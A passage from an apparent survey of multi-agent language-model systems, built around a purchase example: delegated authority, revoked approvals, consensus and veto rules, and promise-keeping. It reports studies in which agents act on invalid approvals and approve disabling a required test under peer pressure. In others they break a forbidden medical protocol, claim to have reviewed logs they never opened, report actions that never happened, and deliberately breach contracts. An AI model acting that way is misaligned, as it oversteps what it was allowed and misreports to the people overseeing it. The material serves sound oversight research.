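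The first defence therefore looks better for the purchase, provided the original request contains the limit. If the company left the limit to common sense, the model that writes the rules has to guess it, and every check relies on that guess.

### Who speaks, who authorizes and who acts

The defences separate a message from the authority behind it. Zhu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Who Speaks, Who Authorizes, Who Acts?*, divide an agent system into three sets of relationships:

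- **Communication:** which agents can send messages to which others.
- **Authorization:** which people or services, alone or together, can approve an action.
- **Execution:** which agents can request the action from a tool, and whether the tool checks the approval first.

The paper's example is a $100 expense claim that nobody has properly approved. An agent can deliver the message "approved" without being entitled to approve anything, and the agent that receives it may be able to request the payment. In the purchase, the orchestrator communicates, the company authorizes, and the negotiator executes when it sends the acceptance.

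They measure the strength of an authorization rule by the smallest group that can satisfy it:

authority cut = size of the smallest group whose signatures are sufficient

If any one director can approve an order, the cut is one. If two of three must sign, the cut is two, and a single dishonest or hacked director can't produce a valid approval. This holds only if the signers control separate keys. If the orchestrator holds all three keys, it can approve the order alone, no matter how many signatures are on record.

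Zhu and colleagues then tested the three parts separately. Using 120 tasks and four models, they changed the route a message took but kept its final wording the same. None of 27 comparisons showed a large effect, defined in advance as at least ten points. When agents along the route could rewrite the message, ten of 27 comparisons showed a large effect, although the effects differed between models and none appeared in more than two of the four. In one setting, the same change of route lowered the rate of unjustified actions by 33 points for GPT-5.4 and raised it by 7 for Llama 4 Maverick. How agents reword a message seems to matter more than the route it takes, which fits the losses in MasDrift.

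Another test gave the models invalid approvals. Nemotron 3 Super requested the protected action anyway in 52.1% of trials, Llama 4 Maverick in 54.2%, GPT-5.4 in 0.8%, and Claude Sonnet 5 in none. The tool's code checked the approvals and guaranteed that none of the actions was carried out, so a company that looked only at completed payments would have seen no difference between the models.

### When another agent says "approved"

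An approval that one agent relays to another is just communication, and the software for Anthropic's agent teams labels a teammate's messages accordingly.

Models don't reliably make this distinction themselves. In an early test of 24 tasks, Zhu and colleagues added an authenticated delegation to a claim, so that it appeared to come from someone with authority to approve. With the delegation added, Claude Sonnet 5 and Nemotron 3 Super chose the protected action 33 to 42 points more often when the claim was false, and the increase was about the same when it was true. The delegation made the models more willing to act without helping them tell real approvals from false ones.

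A later test showed the models a verified identity that had no authority to approve. Nemotron 3 Super's rate of acting on false claims fell from 50% to zero, while Claude Sonnet 5 stayed at zero and Llama 4 Maverick at 98.3%. The tasks were artificial, and Nemotron also reacted strongly to metadata that should have had no effect. The results are still a good reason not to let the payment agent decide from a message's wording whether the company has approved an order.

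Even a valid signature proves only that the right person approved the claim, not that the claim is true. If a director signs because the orchestrator wrongly reported that the checker had no objection, the tool will still accept the approval.

### More agents can mean more holders of the same power

Developers often add an agent hoping it will act as a check. *AuthorityLens* (Chen, Jing and colleagues, 2026) measured whether this works in three coding agents (Codex, OpenCode and Google's Gemini CLI). The study listed 599 outcomes that require some authority, such as deleting a file outside the project or reading a password file. For each of 13 configurations, it determined which outcomes the system could bring about and the smallest group of participants, human or AI, that could bring about each one.

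| Configuration | Possible outcomes, of 599 | Average number of participants needed |
|---|---|---|
| Codex, asks the user | 597 | 1.467 |
| Codex, Full Access | 599 | 1.000 |
| OpenCode, Build | 537 | 1.000 |
| OpenCode, Plan | 537 | 1.000 |
| Gemini CLI, default | 552 | 1.857 |
| Gemini CLI, default with a model reviewer | 552 | 2.837 |

Codex's Full Access mode adds only two outcomes, but 279 others no longer need a second participant, so the main agent can do everything alone. OpenCode's Plan mode stops the main agent from editing files with the usual tool, but this changes nothing in these measurements because the agent can still use the command line or delegate the work. Gemini CLI's Plan mode removes the command line and leaves only 76 possible outcomes.

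A third measure gives each participant a score. For every outcome, it receives 1 if it can act alone, 1/2 if it needs one other participant, 1/3 if it needs two, and nothing if it can't contribute. The score is the average. In Codex's asking mode, the main agent can bring about 318 outcomes alone and 279 with the user:

(318 + 279/2) / 599 = 0.764

Any subagent that Codex creates with the same permissions also scores 0.764, and the main agent's score doesn't fall. Chen and colleagues call this replication. A required reviewer instead lowers the main agent's score, which they call separation. For example, adding a model reviewer to Gemini CLI's least restrictive mode lowers the main agent's score from 0.916 to 0.468.

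The rule that delegation may copy authority but not widen it does not limit the number of copies. If the orchestrator creates five negotiators, each with the same €10,000 limit, no agent has more authority than before. But if each accepts a €9,000 order, the orders total €45,000. If the company meant €10,000 in total, the system needs a shared running total as well as a limit on each agent.

The checker didn't protect the company because the negotiator could send an acceptance alone. The smallest sufficient group therefore had one member, with or without a checker. If the email tool blocked any acceptance that lacked the checker's clearance and the company's signature, the smallest group would be the negotiator, the checker and the company.

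These scores describe what a system can do, not how likely it is to do it. Chen and colleagues may have missed some ways of reaching an outcome, in which case the real systems are less restricted than the table suggests. A careless reviewer counts as much as a careful one in the scores, and people accept most permission prompts.

### An approval must still hold when the act takes effect

Even a permission that arrives intact can go out of date. Suppose the company signs an approval for 500 units at €19 each, or €9,500 in total, and withdraws it ten minutes later. The negotiator read the approval before it was withdrawn and is still writing its email. Checking the email against the original request wouldn't reveal the withdrawal, because the request hasn't changed.

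Santos-Grueiro (2026), in *Temporary Authority, Permanent Effects*, proposes that the system check authority at the commit point, the moment when an act takes effect and nobody can silently withdraw it. At that moment, at least one approval must meet all of these conditions:

- It is still in force and covers this exact act.
- The facts it depended on have not changed.
- Any steps that had to come first are complete.
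- The request that the tool is about to carry out is the one the approval describes.
- Nobody has cancelled the part of the workflow that is making the request.

The same approval must meet all the conditions. Suppose the company approves the supplier's first quote and never withdraws that approval. The supplier then sends a second quote, which the company approves and later rejects. A system might check separately whether any approval is in force and whether any approval concerned the current quote. The first check passes because of the old approval and the second because of the withdrawn one, even though no approval in force covers the current quote.

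Real products have had related faults. Santos-Grueiro collected 17 security advisories about faults, all since fixed, in the coding tools Cursor and Claude Code and the personal agent OpenClaw. In 12 of them, the product did something the approval didn't cover, such as running a command with arguments the user hadn't seen. In the other five, an approval stayed in force after a change, such as someone rewriting a script the user had approved. Thirteen of the 17 concern OpenClaw, so they don't indicate how common such faults are across products.

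Santos-Grueiro also tested how models respond when an approval or a fact behind it changes during a task. The agents worked on 18 tasks, and their prompt said they could make a change only while the approval and its conditions still held. They received either no signal, a notice of the change, or a tool for looking up the current status. The table gives the number of runs in which the agent completed the task with an unauthorized act:

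| Model | No signal | Notice | Status tool |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 26 of 36 | 15 of 36 | 26 of 36 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 34 of 36 | 10 of 36 | 32 of 36 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 25 of 36 | 1 of 36 | 2 of 36 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 30 of 36 | 0 of 36 | 22 of 36 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 17 of 22 | 0 of 23 | 17 of 27 |

Claude Fable 5 has fewer runs because its provider refused some requests. Many failures in the first column were unavoidable, since the agent had no way to learn that someone had withdrawn the approval. But the agents also missed changes that their ordinary reading tools would have revealed. The status tool helped GPT-5.6 Sol most because that model checked the status after the change in 34 of 36 runs, much more often than the other models did.

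Written rules therefore have limited value here. A laboratory can describe the conduct it wants, as OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025) does for its models, and a deployer can repeat the rule in a prompt, but an agent can't follow a rule about withdrawn approvals if it doesn't know that an approval was withdrawn. Ordinary test scores don't reveal the problem. In three customer-service tasks from an existing benchmark, four of the five models made every change after the customer's account had lost its authorization, and the official scorer gave them full marks because it checked only the final database.

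The service that carries out an act has to check the approval and act in one indivisible step. If the agent checks just beforehand, the approval can still end between the check and the act. In 300 runs with separate services for approvals and records, ordinary rechecks let through every act whose approval ended in that gap, while Santos-Grueiro's system, CommitGate, let through none. CommitGate added less than a millisecond on average to an operation that took about 50 milliseconds.

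When one service holds the approval and another carries out the act, they can't easily share one indivisible step. In that case, CommitGate has the approval service issue a single-use pass that covers only that exact act and expires after a set time. If the company withdraws its approval after the service issues the pass, the agent can still use the pass until it expires. For an order of 500 units, this would hardly matter if the pass lasted ten seconds, but a pass that lasted all afternoon would bring back the original problem.

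In the purchase, the commit point for the agreement is the acceptance email, so a check in the payment tool would come too late. The company would have to send every acceptance through a tool that compares the price, quantity and supplier with a current approval, and give the negotiator no other way to write to suppliers. The tool would also have to recognise acceptances, which is easy with an order form but much harder with an email that ends "Sounds good, go ahead."

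## What is the system's answer when its agents disagree or one refuses?

A permission settles what agents may do, but not what they have decided. In the purchase, the negotiator acted on a yes while the checker had said no, and the system had no way of turning the two into one answer. Since around 1980, computer scientists have studied a similar problem: how separate machines can settle on one value when some of them fail. Ruan, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Reaching Agreement Among Reasoning LLM Agents*, give the three standard requirements, in which a "correct" machine is one that works as it should:

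- **Agreement:** no two correct machines decide on different values.
- **Validity:** correct machines decide only on a value that a correct machine proposed.
- **Termination:** every correct machine eventually decides.

If the negotiator proposes €12,000 and the checker €10,000, a compromise at €11,000 violates validity because neither agent proposed it. Agents that discuss the order forever never decide on different values, but they violate termination. The requirements don't cover whether the value is good or whether anyone had authority to choose it, so four agents that all settled on €12,000 would meet all three.

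### Choosing a number when nothing is at stake

In *Can AI Agents Agree?*, Berdoz, Rugli and Wattenhofer (2026) tested language models on a decision in which no agent had a preference. Each agent starts with a random number from 0 to 50. In every round, it sends all other agents a proposal and a short justification, then votes to stop or continue. The game ends when two-thirds of the agents vote to stop, or after 50 rounds. The group reaches valid consensus only if all honest agents hold the same number and one of them started with it.

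Without any saboteurs, the agents reached valid consensus in 41.6% of 600 games. The rate was 46.6% with four agents and 33.3% with sixteen. Most failed games timed out without a decision rather than ending in a bad one. A warning that saboteurs might be present lowered one model's success rate from 75.4% to 59.1%, even though there were none.

These were small models. Qwen3-8B succeeded in 15.8% of games and Qwen3-14B in 67.4%, so the overall average is weak evidence about the models a company would now use for purchasing.

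Larger models did much better on a simpler task. De Marzo, Castellano and Garcia (2024), in *AI agents can coordinate beyond human scale*, gave 50 agents a choice between two options with no reason to prefer either. One agent at a time saw what all the others had chosen and then chose again. Groups running Claude 3 Opus or GPT-4 Turbo became unanimous in all 20 simulations, while groups running Claude 3 Haiku or GPT-3.5 Turbo never did. For nearly all the models, one formula roughly predicts the chance that an agent picks option A:

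P(A) = ½ [tanh(β·m) + 1]

Here m is A's lead as a share of the group, and β measures how strongly the majority attracts the agent. At β = 0 the agent chooses at random. If β is 3.75 and 30 of the 50 agents favour A, m is 0.2 and the agent picks A about 82% of the time. For most models the attraction weakens as the group grows, until unanimity becomes practically impossible. That happened at about 30 agents for Llama 3 70B, 80 for GPT-4o and 1,000 for GPT-4 Turbo. These models are now old, but the trend suggests that stronger models agree more easily. It also suggests a risk for the purchase, because a checker that follows the majority is poor at catching the majority's mistakes.

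### Agents that want different outcomes

In *Drivers of LLM Consensus Formation Under Competing Incentives*, Jones, Edwards and Hoffmann (2026) placed 36 agents in a network where each could see only its neighbours' choices. Half the agents preferred red and half preferred blue. If all 36 chose the same colour, those who preferred it earned £0.20 each and the others earned £0.15 each. Otherwise, no agent earned anything.

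Six older open models reached consensus in 165 of 2,160 games. GPT-5.6 Sol, which played under fewer conditions, did so in 129 of 180. It gave up its own colour more readily when most of its neighbours had chosen the other one, and it told them about parts of the network they couldn't see.

The shape of the network still mattered. In one version, the agents formed nine tight groups of four, each linked to the next. GPT-5.6 Sol reached consensus on this network in none of 30 games without messages, and in 18 of 30 when neighbours could write to each other. Each group can be unanimous while the network is divided. Likewise, a buying team and a compliance team might each report full agreement, but on opposite answers.

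Jones and colleagues also gave the five best-connected agents a different preference from the other 31. The open models reached consensus in 26 of 180 such games, always on the majority's colour, whereas well-connected minorities can often prevail in experiments with people. A checker that can write to every other agent may therefore still fail to persuade them. A compliance checker is supposed to be stubborn, even though stubborn agents made consensus less likely in this game.

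### Why an agreement can dissolve

Older consensus protocols assume that a decision is final, but language models often change their answers after reading one another's reasoning. In an example from Ruan and colleagues, three agents answer a math problem with 17, 17 and 13. After they exchange reasoning, their answers become 13, 17 and 13. The correct answer is 13, so a system that stopped at the first majority would have reported the wrong answer.

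Ruan and colleagues designed a protocol called Aegean to detect a stable decision. A leader collects the agents' answers and sends them to everyone, and each agent then revises its own. The designer sets two numbers: how many agents must give the same answer in a round, and how many rounds in a row that answer must keep that much support. Suppose both numbers are two. In the example, 17 has enough support in the first round but loses it in the second, when two agents answer 13 and the count starts again. If two agents still answer 13 in the third round, the system reports 13.

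The protocol also saves time by cancelling agents whose answers can no longer affect the result. In the tests, the slowest model in a round took 11 to 64 times as long as the fastest. Aegean made the systems 1.2 to 20 times faster on average, with accuracy within 2.5% of the alternatives. Cancelling slow agents makes sense for mathematics problems, but it could be harmful in the purchase. If the negotiator and the payment agent both said yes for two rounds, the system could cancel a slow checker before it objected, and the log would then contain a cancelled task instead of a refusal.

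Ruan and colleagues prove that later answers are never worse than earlier ones, but their proof assumes that an agent who reads several answers produces one at least as good as the best of them. Their evidence for this assumption is mixed. Llama 3.1-8B's score on a general-knowledge test rose from 43% to 79% after it saw a stronger model's reasoning, but it still got many answers wrong. *From Process Loss to Assembly Bonus* (2026) found that a single agent switching to a worse majority answer can erase a group's gains from discussion.

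### Filtering out extreme proposals

Discarding the most extreme proposals can also help agents agree. Classical theory says that a group of N agents that can all hear each other can be sure of agreeing despite B saboteurs if and only if N is at least 3B + 1. This guarantees that a suitable procedure exists, but not that language models will follow it. Anand and Pappas (2026), in *Resilient Consensus in Agentic AI*, found that 15 honest agents running the small model Llama 3.2 3B often failed to agree on a number even when there were few enough saboteurs for the guarantee to hold.

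They then added a filter in code that removed the B highest and B lowest numbers from those an agent had received, before the agent made its next proposal. With the filter, the agents agreed in nearly every trial. Even without saboteurs, removing six numbers from each end raised the success rate from 60% to 100% in ten trials. The filter added little in a second network, where honest agents already agreed most of the time. The saboteurs in these tests pushed towards the extremes, which the filter removes, so the results may not hold for subtler saboteurs.

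A filter like this can't distinguish a saboteur from a dissenter with a good reason. Suppose five agents propose a maximum price for the order. Four propose €12,000, and the checker proposes €10,000. Removing the highest and lowest numbers leaves three proposals of €12,000 and discards the only one within the company's limit. Such filters are useful for combining estimates, but not for enforcing a limit.

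### Whose "no" is it?

An agent system can fail to say yes for several reasons, and they don't all count as the system's refusal:

| What happened | Who decided | Is it the system's answer? |
|---|---|---|
| A subagent refuses a task or objects to a proposal | The subagent | Only if a rule or a decider adopts it |
| A subagent uses a veto | The subagent, under a rule the designer made | Yes, its "no" is enough |
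| The orchestrator declines | The orchestrator | Yes, if it decides for the system |
| An agent crashes or runs out of time | Nobody | No, although a default may supply one |

The checker's "Over the limit, do not accept" could belong in either of the first two rows. It is a veto only if the design lets the checker block the purchase. In the system described earlier it was an objection, because the negotiator could send the acceptance without the checker's approval.

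A2A's task states distinguish some of these cases. Besides "rejected", Google Cloud's *REST Resource* lists separate states for tasks that failed, were cancelled, or need more information. If the checker crashed and the orchestrator told the supplier, "Our compliance team rejected the price," that would be false, even if declining was sensible.

When agents reach no decision, the system's answer can come from a default. *Decision Protocols in Multi-Agent Large Language Model Conversations* (2026) describes a framework that uses the first agent's solution if voting is still undecided after the last round. If the negotiator went first, a deadlock over the purchase would become an acceptance. For cybersecurity work, OpenAI's *Guardrails and human review* instead recommends blocking an action if its review times out. That seems the better default for the purchase too, since the company can still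 accept later but can't silently withdraw an acceptance it has emailed.

### The purchase under four decision rules

Suppose the orchestrator had asked all the agents before anyone wrote to the supplier. The negotiator, the payment agent and the orchestrator favour the purchase, but the checker opposes it.

| Rule | Result | Effect of the checker's "no" |
|---|---|---|
| Unanimity | No agreement | Blocks the purchase, as any agent's "no" would |
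| Majority | Accept, by three to one | Outvoted |
| Veto for the checker | Reject | Blocks the purchase |
| Orchestrator decides | Accept | Advice only |

Two of the rules produce a yes, though neither yes would replace the company's permission.

Requiring unanimity leaves more questions unanswered. *When Agents Disagree With Themselves* (2026) compared repeated runs of the same agent on the same questions. Answering only when three runs agreed gave 87–88% accuracy, 6 to 14 points better than a single run, but left 38–46% of the questions unanswered. A majority vote improved accuracy by at most two points, because agents tended to repeat the same early mistake.

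Unanimous decisions can also be wrong. According to *Selective Verification in Multi-Agent Orchestration with Large Language Models* (2026), when shared evidence is misleading enough, checking unanimous decisions can bring the greatest benefit. If all four agents had read the same outdated rule file with a €15,000 limit, they would all have agreed to the purchase.

*Owned Edits to a Shared Decision Rule* (2026) tried several voting rules on changes to a decision model that several parties share. Under a two-thirds majority, a change that harmed one party passed with the votes of the two it didn't affect. Under unanimity, a party with mistaken data blocked the right correction in 32 of 200 random cases. Letting a veto stand only if an independent tester confirmed it resolved these conflicts, but the experiment assumed the tester was always right.

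In the purchase, the checker's veto is easy to confirm, because ordinary code can multiply 500 by €24 and compare the result with €10,000. Letting the checker veto on this question therefore seems better than holding a vote. The supplier's reliability is a matter of judgement, so there is more reason to let several agents vote or one agent decide, although votes on linked questions can contradict each other.

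A designated decider needs the power to act on a problem. *Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues, 2026) compared single agents with teams of one manager and eight coders, all running the same Claude model. One task was to build a program that decides which hospital patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The program had to catch nearly every case and keep costs down, but it couldn't do both. With Claude Mythos Preview, the share of cases caught was 59 percentage points lower for the teams' programs than for the single agents' programs. On another task, recommending news articles without spreading misinformation, teams running the same model scored only three points worse on safety than single agents.

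Agents in the teams were less likely to test the whole program or to fix a problem they found. None of peer review, a group chat, or requiring coders to report safety concerns to the manager reliably helped. The checker in the purchase also dealt with its objection by reporting it to the manager. The most reliable remedy combined a written statement of the safety requirements with one agent responsible for the safety of the whole program and able to change any part of it. The study covered only Claude models. Its results suggest that the checker in the purchase should have the power to stop the acceptance as well as a duty to report.

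### Keeping a disagreement on record

The way a system combines its agents' answers can change the outcome, even when the answers stay the same. *Ontology-Governed Epistemic Authorization in Heterogeneous LLM Multi-Agent Systems* (Shan, Zhang and Liu, 2026) describes three agents reading about a software flaw. Two report that a working attack is "confirmed", and the third reports "unknown". A majority vote records "confirmed", and the company's policy then calls for an immediate repair.

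Their alternative records "conflicting" whenever the agents differ. The system then works out what the policy would require for every possible value, and acts only if they all lead to the same action. Here the policy could require any of three actions, so the system abstains, which the benchmark counts as correct.

Researchers applied several rules to the same recorded answers in 36 cases. The system should have abstained in 12 of them and acted in the other 24.

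| How the system combines answers | Acted when it should have abstained (of 12) | Gave a decision when it should have (of 24) |
|---|---|---|
| Keeps every disagreement | 0 | 71% |
| Majority vote | 1 | 83% |
| Last agent to write wins | 2 to 4, depending on the order | 79–92% |
| One definite value overrides "unknown" | 6 | 88% |

Shan and colleagues prove that keeping more possibilities open can never cause such a system to authorize more actions. However, the system also decides less often. The safety advantage over majority voting comes from a single case, so the experiment is better evidence of how the rules work than of which one is best.

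The method would help with the purchase. If the agents disagree about the supplier's reliability but the price is €12,000, the answer is "reject" whether or not the supplier is reliable, so they don't need to settle the disagreement. At €9,500, the answer would depend on the supplier's reliability, and the system should ask the company.

### When many agents press one

An agent may also drop its refusal under pressure from the others. Wu, Pappu and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Measuring AI Agents as Teammates with Collaborative Intelligence*, using a software task in which a teammate asks the model to approve switching off a required test. Claude Opus 5.5 approved in 22% of runs when one teammate asked, and in 43–48% when four or more backed the request. With fifteen neutral teammates instead of fifteen supporters, it approved in 8%, so the increase came from pressure rather than team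 size alone. Claude Fable 5.1's rate rose from zero to 11% with sixteen teammates. GPT-6 Astra, GPT-6.1 Sol and Gemini 4 Argon never approved.

In a simulated hospital emergency, a protocol forbade a fourth attempt to insert a breathing tube. GLM-5.3 allowed the attempt in 19% of runs when a single teammate asked, and in 42% when fifteen others supported the request. In one run it first refused, then acknowledged the rule and called the attempt "the one deviation".

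According to *LLMs Trust Their Own* (2026), models were more likely to adopt a wrong answer when the agents agreeing on it belonged to the model's own group, and less likely when they belonged to another. *Silent Dissent* (2026) reports that agents that yield to a majority still represent their original premise. If the checker changed its answer because three other agents urged it to, the record would contain four approvals but no new reason to think the price was acceptable.

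One precaution is to collect and store each agent's answer before it sees the other agents' answers. This may not reduce accuracy much. *Minority Sentinel* (2026) cites research in which debating agents were no more accurate than agents answering independently when the researchers combined both sets of answers in the same way.

A missing objection is also weak evidence. Wu and colleagues asked models to review their teammates' test logs, one of which had deleted entries. In 74% of runs with sixteen teammates, the two Claude models opened only some of the logs, made claims about all of them, and missed the deletion. This never happened with four or fewer teammates. GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.1 Sol opened every log, even in the largest teams. A reviewer's report of no problems therefore counts only for what the reviewer read.

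### A second opinion or an override?

After the checker says no, the orchestrator might give the order to another checker, which says yes. Whether this overrides the refusal depends first on why the original checker refused.

If the first checker refused because it couldn't open the supplier's certificate, an agent with the right tool can take over without overruling anyone. If the supplier cuts its price to €19 a unit, any checker, including the first, could reasonably give a different answer because the question has changed. But if the first checker refused because €12,000 exceeds the company's limit, a second checker would be wrong to say yes, since only the company can raise the limit.

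A second opinion makes most sense when the refusal was a judgement, for example that the supplier seemed unreliable. The new reviewer should then know the objection and the reason for it, both answers should stay on record, and someone with the authority to decide should choose between them. Language models can answer the same question differently in different runs, so a later yes doesn't prove that the earlier no was wrong. If the orchestrator kept only the yes, the log would show a clearance but not the reviewers' disagreement.

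It also matters whether the rule was set before the disagreement. A company can decide in advance that two checkers review every large order and that a director settles any disagreement. But if one checker says no and the orchestrator only then decides to count another checker's answer instead, it has overruled the first checker, even if it calls the new review a second opinion.

A replacement agent may also be less independent than it looks. Wu and colleagues had models take over sessions in which a weaker model had cheated or written a false record. The leading models handled 81% of these sessions correctly, compared with 97% when they did the same tasks from the start. They often noticed the problem but left it in place. A second checker that inherits a file already marked "cleared" could also notice a problem and leave it uncorrected.

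### Where in the chain a check runs

A refusal can stop an action only if the check runs before the action. In OpenAI's developer kit, input checks run only for the first agent in a chain, and output checks run only for the agent that produces the final result. If the orchestrator starts and finishes the job, neither check covers the email that the negotiator sends in between. An input check can also run at the same time as the agent to save time, but then the agent may have started work before the check blocks it.

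OpenAI therefore recommends placing checks next to the tool that has the outside effect, which in the purchase is the email tool. A developer can also require approval for a tool, so that the run pauses before the tool acts, even if the agent calling it is several levels down. The run continues only after a person or a policy approves or rejects the call. A rejection applies to one specific email, and the company can record who rejected it.

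Some checks change a message instead of refusing it. Pydantic, which publishes another agent framework, offers ready-made checks that replace access keys or card numbers in an agent's output and let the rest through, because blocking the whole output would lose the agent's work. That is sensible for a leaked key. But if a check changed "500 units at €24" to "416 units at €24" to keep the order under €10,000, the supplier would receive an acceptance that no agent had written, for a quantity the supplier had never quoted.

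## Do language-model agents keep their promises and let the right people cancel them?

Suppose the company raises its limit, signs the order for 500 units at €24, and the negotiator accepts with everyone's approval. The buying system has now promised the supplier €12,000 on delivery, and its agents will make smaller promises along the way. A promise can then go wrong in three ways:

- **Nothing could ever have carried it out.** The negotiator writes, "I'll confirm the delivery slot on Friday," but nothing will start the negotiator again on Friday.
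- **The system could keep it but doesn't.** The goods arrive, and the payment agent holds back the money.
- **The system listens to the wrong person about cancelling it.** The payment agent drops the payment because a colleague wrote "don't bother", or pays after the supplier has let the buyer off.

Experiments in 2026 measured all three, though mostly with one model at a time.

### Promises that nothing can carry out

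Tang and colleagues use the term "empty commitment" for a promise that an agent has no means of keeping when it makes it. For example, "I'll remind you tomorrow" is empty if the chatbot runs only when its user writes to it. A developer can detect an empty commitment from a single reply and the agent's settings, without waiting to see what happens.

A promise is feasible if the agent has some way to do the promised act within the time allowed when the condition comes true. "I'll email you the summary" is not feasible if the agent has no email tool, nor is "A colleague will call you back" if the agent can't pass work to a colleague.

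Tang and colleagues call a feasible promise anchored if, in the same turn, the agent calls a tool that can make the promised act happen, such as a scheduler for a reminder. If the agent has a scheduler but writes "I'll remind you at nine" without using it, the promise is unanchored. They also count false reports of finished actions as failures.

The test used 293 requests that invite a promise, such as to send a reminder, call back or remember something next time. Four open models with 8 to 14 billion parameters answered every request in five setups. The prompts did not mention when the agent would run or what it would remember.

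| Tools the agent had | Replies that failed |
|---|---|
| None | 45.9% |
| Clock, calculator and document search | 32.8% |
| The same, plus a scheduler | 14.8% |
| The same, plus memory across conversations | 28.8% |
| The same, plus tickets to a human team | 23.7% |

When the models had no tools, 37.2% of replies contained an empty promise and another 8.7% reported an action that never happened. The failure rate ranged from 35.5% for Qwen3.5 9B to 59.7% for Ministral 3 14B, but GPT-6.1 Sol, a frontier model, failed in only 4.4% of its replies. In most of its other replies, it said plainly what it couldn't do or told the user how to get the result another way.

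The exact figure for the small models is uncertain. The automatic checker sometimes flagged replies that human annotators considered harmless, and correcting for this could lower the 45.9% to 31.5%. The researchers also wrote about half the requests from templates that concentrated on the kinds of request that draw the most promises. On requests adapted from real commands to voice assistants, the failure rate was 26.2%. GPT-6.1 Sol also judged every reply, including its own. But the gap between it and the small models is too wide for these problems to explain, so a company that uses small models as cheap subagents still has reason to worry.

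Models didn't always use the tools they had. With a scheduler available, the small models made no tool call for 7.6% of the promises that needed one, excluding replies that mainly asked for a missing detail such as the time. For GPT-6.1 Sol the figure was 1.2%. With the memory tool, Llama 3.1 8B saved something in 62.8% of replies and falsely claimed to have saved something in 2.0%. The other three models used the tool in under 20% of replies and made the false claim in 11 to 16%.

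The role in the prompt also changed what the models promised. They made 1.3% of their promises on behalf of other people when acting as general assistants without tools, compared with 27.3% when acting as customer support for a utility company. An agent that negotiates with suppliers in a company's name has a similar role, so it may be prone to promises like "our payment team will settle this on delivery".

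When the support agents could create tickets, the test counted none of their promises on behalf of colleagues as empty. But it checked only that the agent had called a suitable tool, not whether the ticket matched the promise or whether the human team would have acted on it.

### The price of fewer empty promises

An agent can avoid empty promises by refusing everything, so Tang and colleagues also measured over-refusal, the share of feasible requests that it declined. They tried three fixes on the small models. The first adds a few facts to the prompt about when the agent runs and what it remembers. The second adds instructions to call the right tool immediately or say no. The third runs the checker on every reply and has the model rewrite any that fail. The table shows changes in percentage points.

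| Fix | Failures, no tools | Failures, with scheduler | Over-refusal, with scheduler |
|---|---|---|---|
| Facts about the agent | −20.9 | −0.1 | +1.9 |
| Instructions | −40.6 | −4.4 | +8.8 |
| Check and rewrite | −42.5 | −12.5 | +0.8 |

The facts helped only when the agent had no way to act. A model told that it won't be running tomorrow may decline to promise a reminder, but this information doesn't make it use the scheduler. The instructions worked better, but they also led models to decline reminders they could have set.

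Rewriting removed the most failures and added the fewest refusals, although over-refusal rose by 5 points in the setup with memory. It doesn't add the missing tool call, so the user gets an accurate message but no reminder. The accurate message would still help the supplier, who could make other arrangements once they learned that nobody would confirm the slot on Friday.

### Breaking a promise because it pays

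An agent may have a reason to break a promise it is able to keep. In *Cheap Talk, Empty Promise*, Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2026) had nine models play six one-shot games in groups of three to five. In one game, diners split a bill equally, so each gains by ordering the expensive dish at the others' expense. Before choosing, the model saw what it had "publicly announced" and what the other players had announced. It then chose in private, with no penalty for departing from its announcement.

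On average, the models departed from their announcements in 56.6% of scenarios. The rate ranged from 29.4% for Qwen3-30B to 68.2% for Gemini 3 Flash.

Some departures from an announced action helped everyone. In a three-player fishing game, the lake collapses and nobody gets anything if the total catch exceeds nine. Suppose the model has announced that it will catch two fish, and the other two players have announced four each. If all three keep their word, they catch ten and destroy the lake, but if the model catches only one, they all keep their fish. Shi and colleagues therefore recorded who would gain from each departure, assuming the others kept their word. The table shows how often the models took each kind of opportunity when a scenario offered it.

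| Who gains from the departure | How often models took it |
|---|---|
| The model, at no cost to the group | 72.9% |
| The model, at the group's expense | 38.4% |
| The group, but not the model | 27.7% |
| Neither | 19.3% |

The 56.6% figure is weaker evidence about promise-keeping than it seems. The researchers assigned the announcements, so the models never promised anything, and the prompt told them to maximise their own payout. In another game, each player announces a gift of zero to five tokens to a common pool, and giving nothing always pays best. GPT-5 departed from its announcement in 83% of these scenarios. A player that ignored the announcements and always gave nothing would depart at the same rate, five in six, because one assigned announcement in six is zero.

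The models' explanations also suggest that they often ignored the announcements. Shi and colleagues had another model rate 20,428 explanations for broken announcements. About half did not mention the announcement, and for GPT-5 mini the share was 83%. The explanations were brief, so they may have left out things the model considered. But a payment agent whose only instruction is to keep costs down might similarly treat a promise to a supplier as irrelevant.

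More recent models did break real contract terms. Sajja and Zimmermann (2026), in *Evaluating Rational Contracting in Natural Language*, gave three models 180 catering contracts to carry out, with payments and deliveries in alternating weeks. The other party was a program that kept to the contract until the model broke it. As suppliers, Gemini 3.6 Flash broke the contract first in 16% of games, GPT-5.6 Sol in 29% and Claude Opus 5 in 42%. A program designed to comply broke it first in 3%, because prices and losses in transit varied by chance. In one game, Claude Opus 5 delivered as agreed until the remaining payments no longer covered the cost of its ingredients, then deliberately stopped.

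As a customer, GPT-5.6 Sol was the first to break the contract in 90% of games, usually by withholding the final payment after all the goods had arrived. The supplier in the purchase would face the same risk, because the buyer pays only on delivery.

The models broke contracts that were easy to satisfy about as often as contracts that left much to luck, so difficulty doesn't explain these results. A preliminary analysis of the models' reasoning classed 94% of the customers' breaches as deliberate.

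The models in these games were instructed only to maximise their own gain. When Sajja and Zimmermann told the models not to break the contract first, or told them that they would deal with the same partner again, breach rates fell to between 3% and 13%, and the models earned less. A deployer can therefore prevent most of these breaches with an instruction, but it earns more by leaving the instruction out, and the supplier can't see the prompt.

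### Agreements that agents make with each other

Agents also abandon agreements they have just negotiated. Yao, Zou and Hawkins (2026), in *Talk is Cheap, Communication is Hard*, had pairs of agents share a limited supply of materials. In every round, the agents exchanged up to five messages each and then placed their orders separately. If the orders together exceeded the supply, both agents got nothing. A language model that read the transcripts found an abandoned agreement in 17.1% of 2,880 rounds.

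Some agents proposed a split and then worked out a new order from scratch, without mentioning the split in their private notes. Others broke the deal when they noticed a more profitable order. For one pair of models, Yao and colleagues gave each agent full details of the other's projects. The rate fell only from 14.8% to 13.8%, so ignorance of the other side's needs was not the main cause. The labels are approximate because they matched a human reader's only moderately well, and the models were small or are now outdated.

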